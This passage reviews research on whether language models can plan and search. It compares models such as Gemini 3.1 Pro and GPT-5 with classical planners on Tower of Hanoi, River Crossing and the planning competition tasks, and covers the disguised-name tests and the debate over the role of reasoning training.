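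Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests had caused some of the failures. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the researchers had marked models as failing these puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, each move takes about ten tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a full solution for 12 disks but not 13. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though the number of trials was small.

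The Apple researchers then removed the impossible puzzles and the largest towers, but kept their conclusion. The models had failed at sizes well below the token limit, as Lawsen acknowledged. With eight disks, they typically made their first wrong move after only 40 or 50 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Limits on answer length therefore can't explain all the failures.

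Tower of Hanoi is a weak test of search, however, because a simple rule determines every move. The difficulty is following the rule for many moves without a mistake. To complete 255 moves half the time, a model that can't correct itself must get each move right 99.7% of the time. The program that Lawsen requested is a standard programming exercise, so writing it shows that a model knows the method but not that it can carry it out.

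River Crossing is more informative. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. This takes nearly 200 crossings, but the model only has to repeat a routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences work and it had to find one of them.

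### A test on 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues used much harder tasks than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight puzzles from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so the models are unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. Each model received the formal rules, the task and solved examples from two other puzzles. It had one attempt and no tools, and a program checked its plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task on a single processor core.

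Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, and LAMA, an older planner that researchers often use for comparison, solved 204. GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

The researchers also replaced all the names in every task with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner. The last column of the table shows the results for Gemini.

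| Tasks solved out of 45 | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
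| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total out of 360 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's lead comes from two puzzles, Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 89 of 90 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six puzzles together, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini solved 156. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well when a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. In Spanner, for example, picking up every spanner on the way to the gate is enough.

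Gemini was furthest behind the planner in Rovers, where a plan may have to coordinate up to 29 robots. It also trailed in Sokoban, where dead ends should make search very important, although the planner failed about half of those tasks too.

Several of the models' plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps for the lift puzzle. Writing a valid plan that long takes impressive accuracy, but it isn't evidence of search, because a lift can serve its passengers one at a time.

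### Recognising a disguised puzzle

In 2023, the best evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar words came from tests with disguised names. When the names were disguised, the number of tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fell only from 245 to 231. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1 from 20 to none.

A model can still recognise a disguised puzzle from its structure. Gemini's visible reasoning shows that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four puzzles. Recognition probably doesn't explain its high score, because it lost seven tasks overall on the four puzzles it identified and seven on the four it didn't. Small differences may be due to chance, since each model had only one attempt per task. Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier version, solved 39 Blocksworld tasks with disguised names and 35 with normal ones.

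The disguise did make the tasks more laborious. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning for them, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

### Cost and shortest plans

The classical planners typically solved a task within seconds on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. Their test accepted any valid plan, but they report that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one.

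A newer model has helped to improve on those planners by writing code for a search program. In *LeanPlan* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program for each of 13 puzzles to estimate how far a state is from the goal, and a computer-checked proof that the estimate is never too high. These estimates do part of the job of AlphaGo's value network, and a conventional search program uses them to find plans that are guaranteed to be the best possible. The system solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading planner of this kind. On 270 tasks from three puzzles that had not been public before, it solved 67 and Scorpion solved 51.

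### Whether the models search

The reasoning that Corrêa and colleagues read combines known strategies for particular puzzles with general problem solving. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that Google's public interface shows only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, so reading that summary can't settle whether Gemini searches. They measured the length of the full reasoning instead.

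Gemini 3 Pro was tested on Blocksworld tasks that split into independent parts. The goal was to build one tower from blocks buried in different towers, so the model could uncover and place the blocks one at a time. It solved tasks with more than 100 of these blocks, while LAMA, limited to 60 seconds, stopped solving them at about 25.

Gemini's successful answers used about 47 tokens of reasoning for each step of the shortest plan, whatever the size of the puzzle. A search comparing many alternatives would normally need more tokens per step as the number of options grew. The constant rate suggests Gemini followed a fixed procedure, and Bohnet and colleagues also conclude that it worked through the blocks in sequence.

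They then put two of the needed blocks in each tower, so that the simple procedure no longer gave the shortest plan. Gemini still solved about 58% of the tasks, but the share with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. This is what one would expect from a procedure that suits one kind of task. (The 21% is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that Gemini's plans were almost perfectly optimal.)

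Tests of smaller models suggest why search might remain difficult. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about individual parts of planning. Larger models, and models that wrote out their reasoning, were better at judging whether an action was allowed and what it would change, but hardly any better at judging whether a state could ever be reached, which a searcher needs to do to recognise a dead end. The researchers also gave the models files for recording visited states, states still to explore and dead ends. Seven of the eight models that could use the files did no better overall than with ordinary written reasoning.

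### What caused the improvement

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 came out four months apart in 2025, and GPT-5 solved ten times as many tasks. Corrêa and colleagues think the likely reason is GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning. This is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't published the training details, and the two models may also differ in size and data. GPT-5 also reasons at length before it answers, whereas GPT-4.1 was prompted to give only the plan. Without a version of GPT-5 that lacks the reasoning training, we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

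The Apple experiments come closer to a controlled comparison, because DeepSeek built R1 and the ordinary chat model V3 from the same base model. Shojaee and colleagues compared such pairs of reasoning and ordinary models using the same total number of tokens, so the ordinary model could make more attempts. The ordinary model did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning model did better on moderately hard ones, and both failed the hardest. Reasoning training thus seems to have helped more than extra attempts, but only on the moderately hard puzzles. R1 also learned from prepared examples of reasoning, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on its own attempts.

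Solving an open mathematical problem is stronger evidence of an AI system's ability than any puzzle score, because the system can't recall a solution that nobody has found. But a finished proof doesn't show whether the system found it by trying and rejecting alternatives, or whether a separate program guided the search, as in AlphaProof. Nor does it show how much of the ability came from training on failed attempts.
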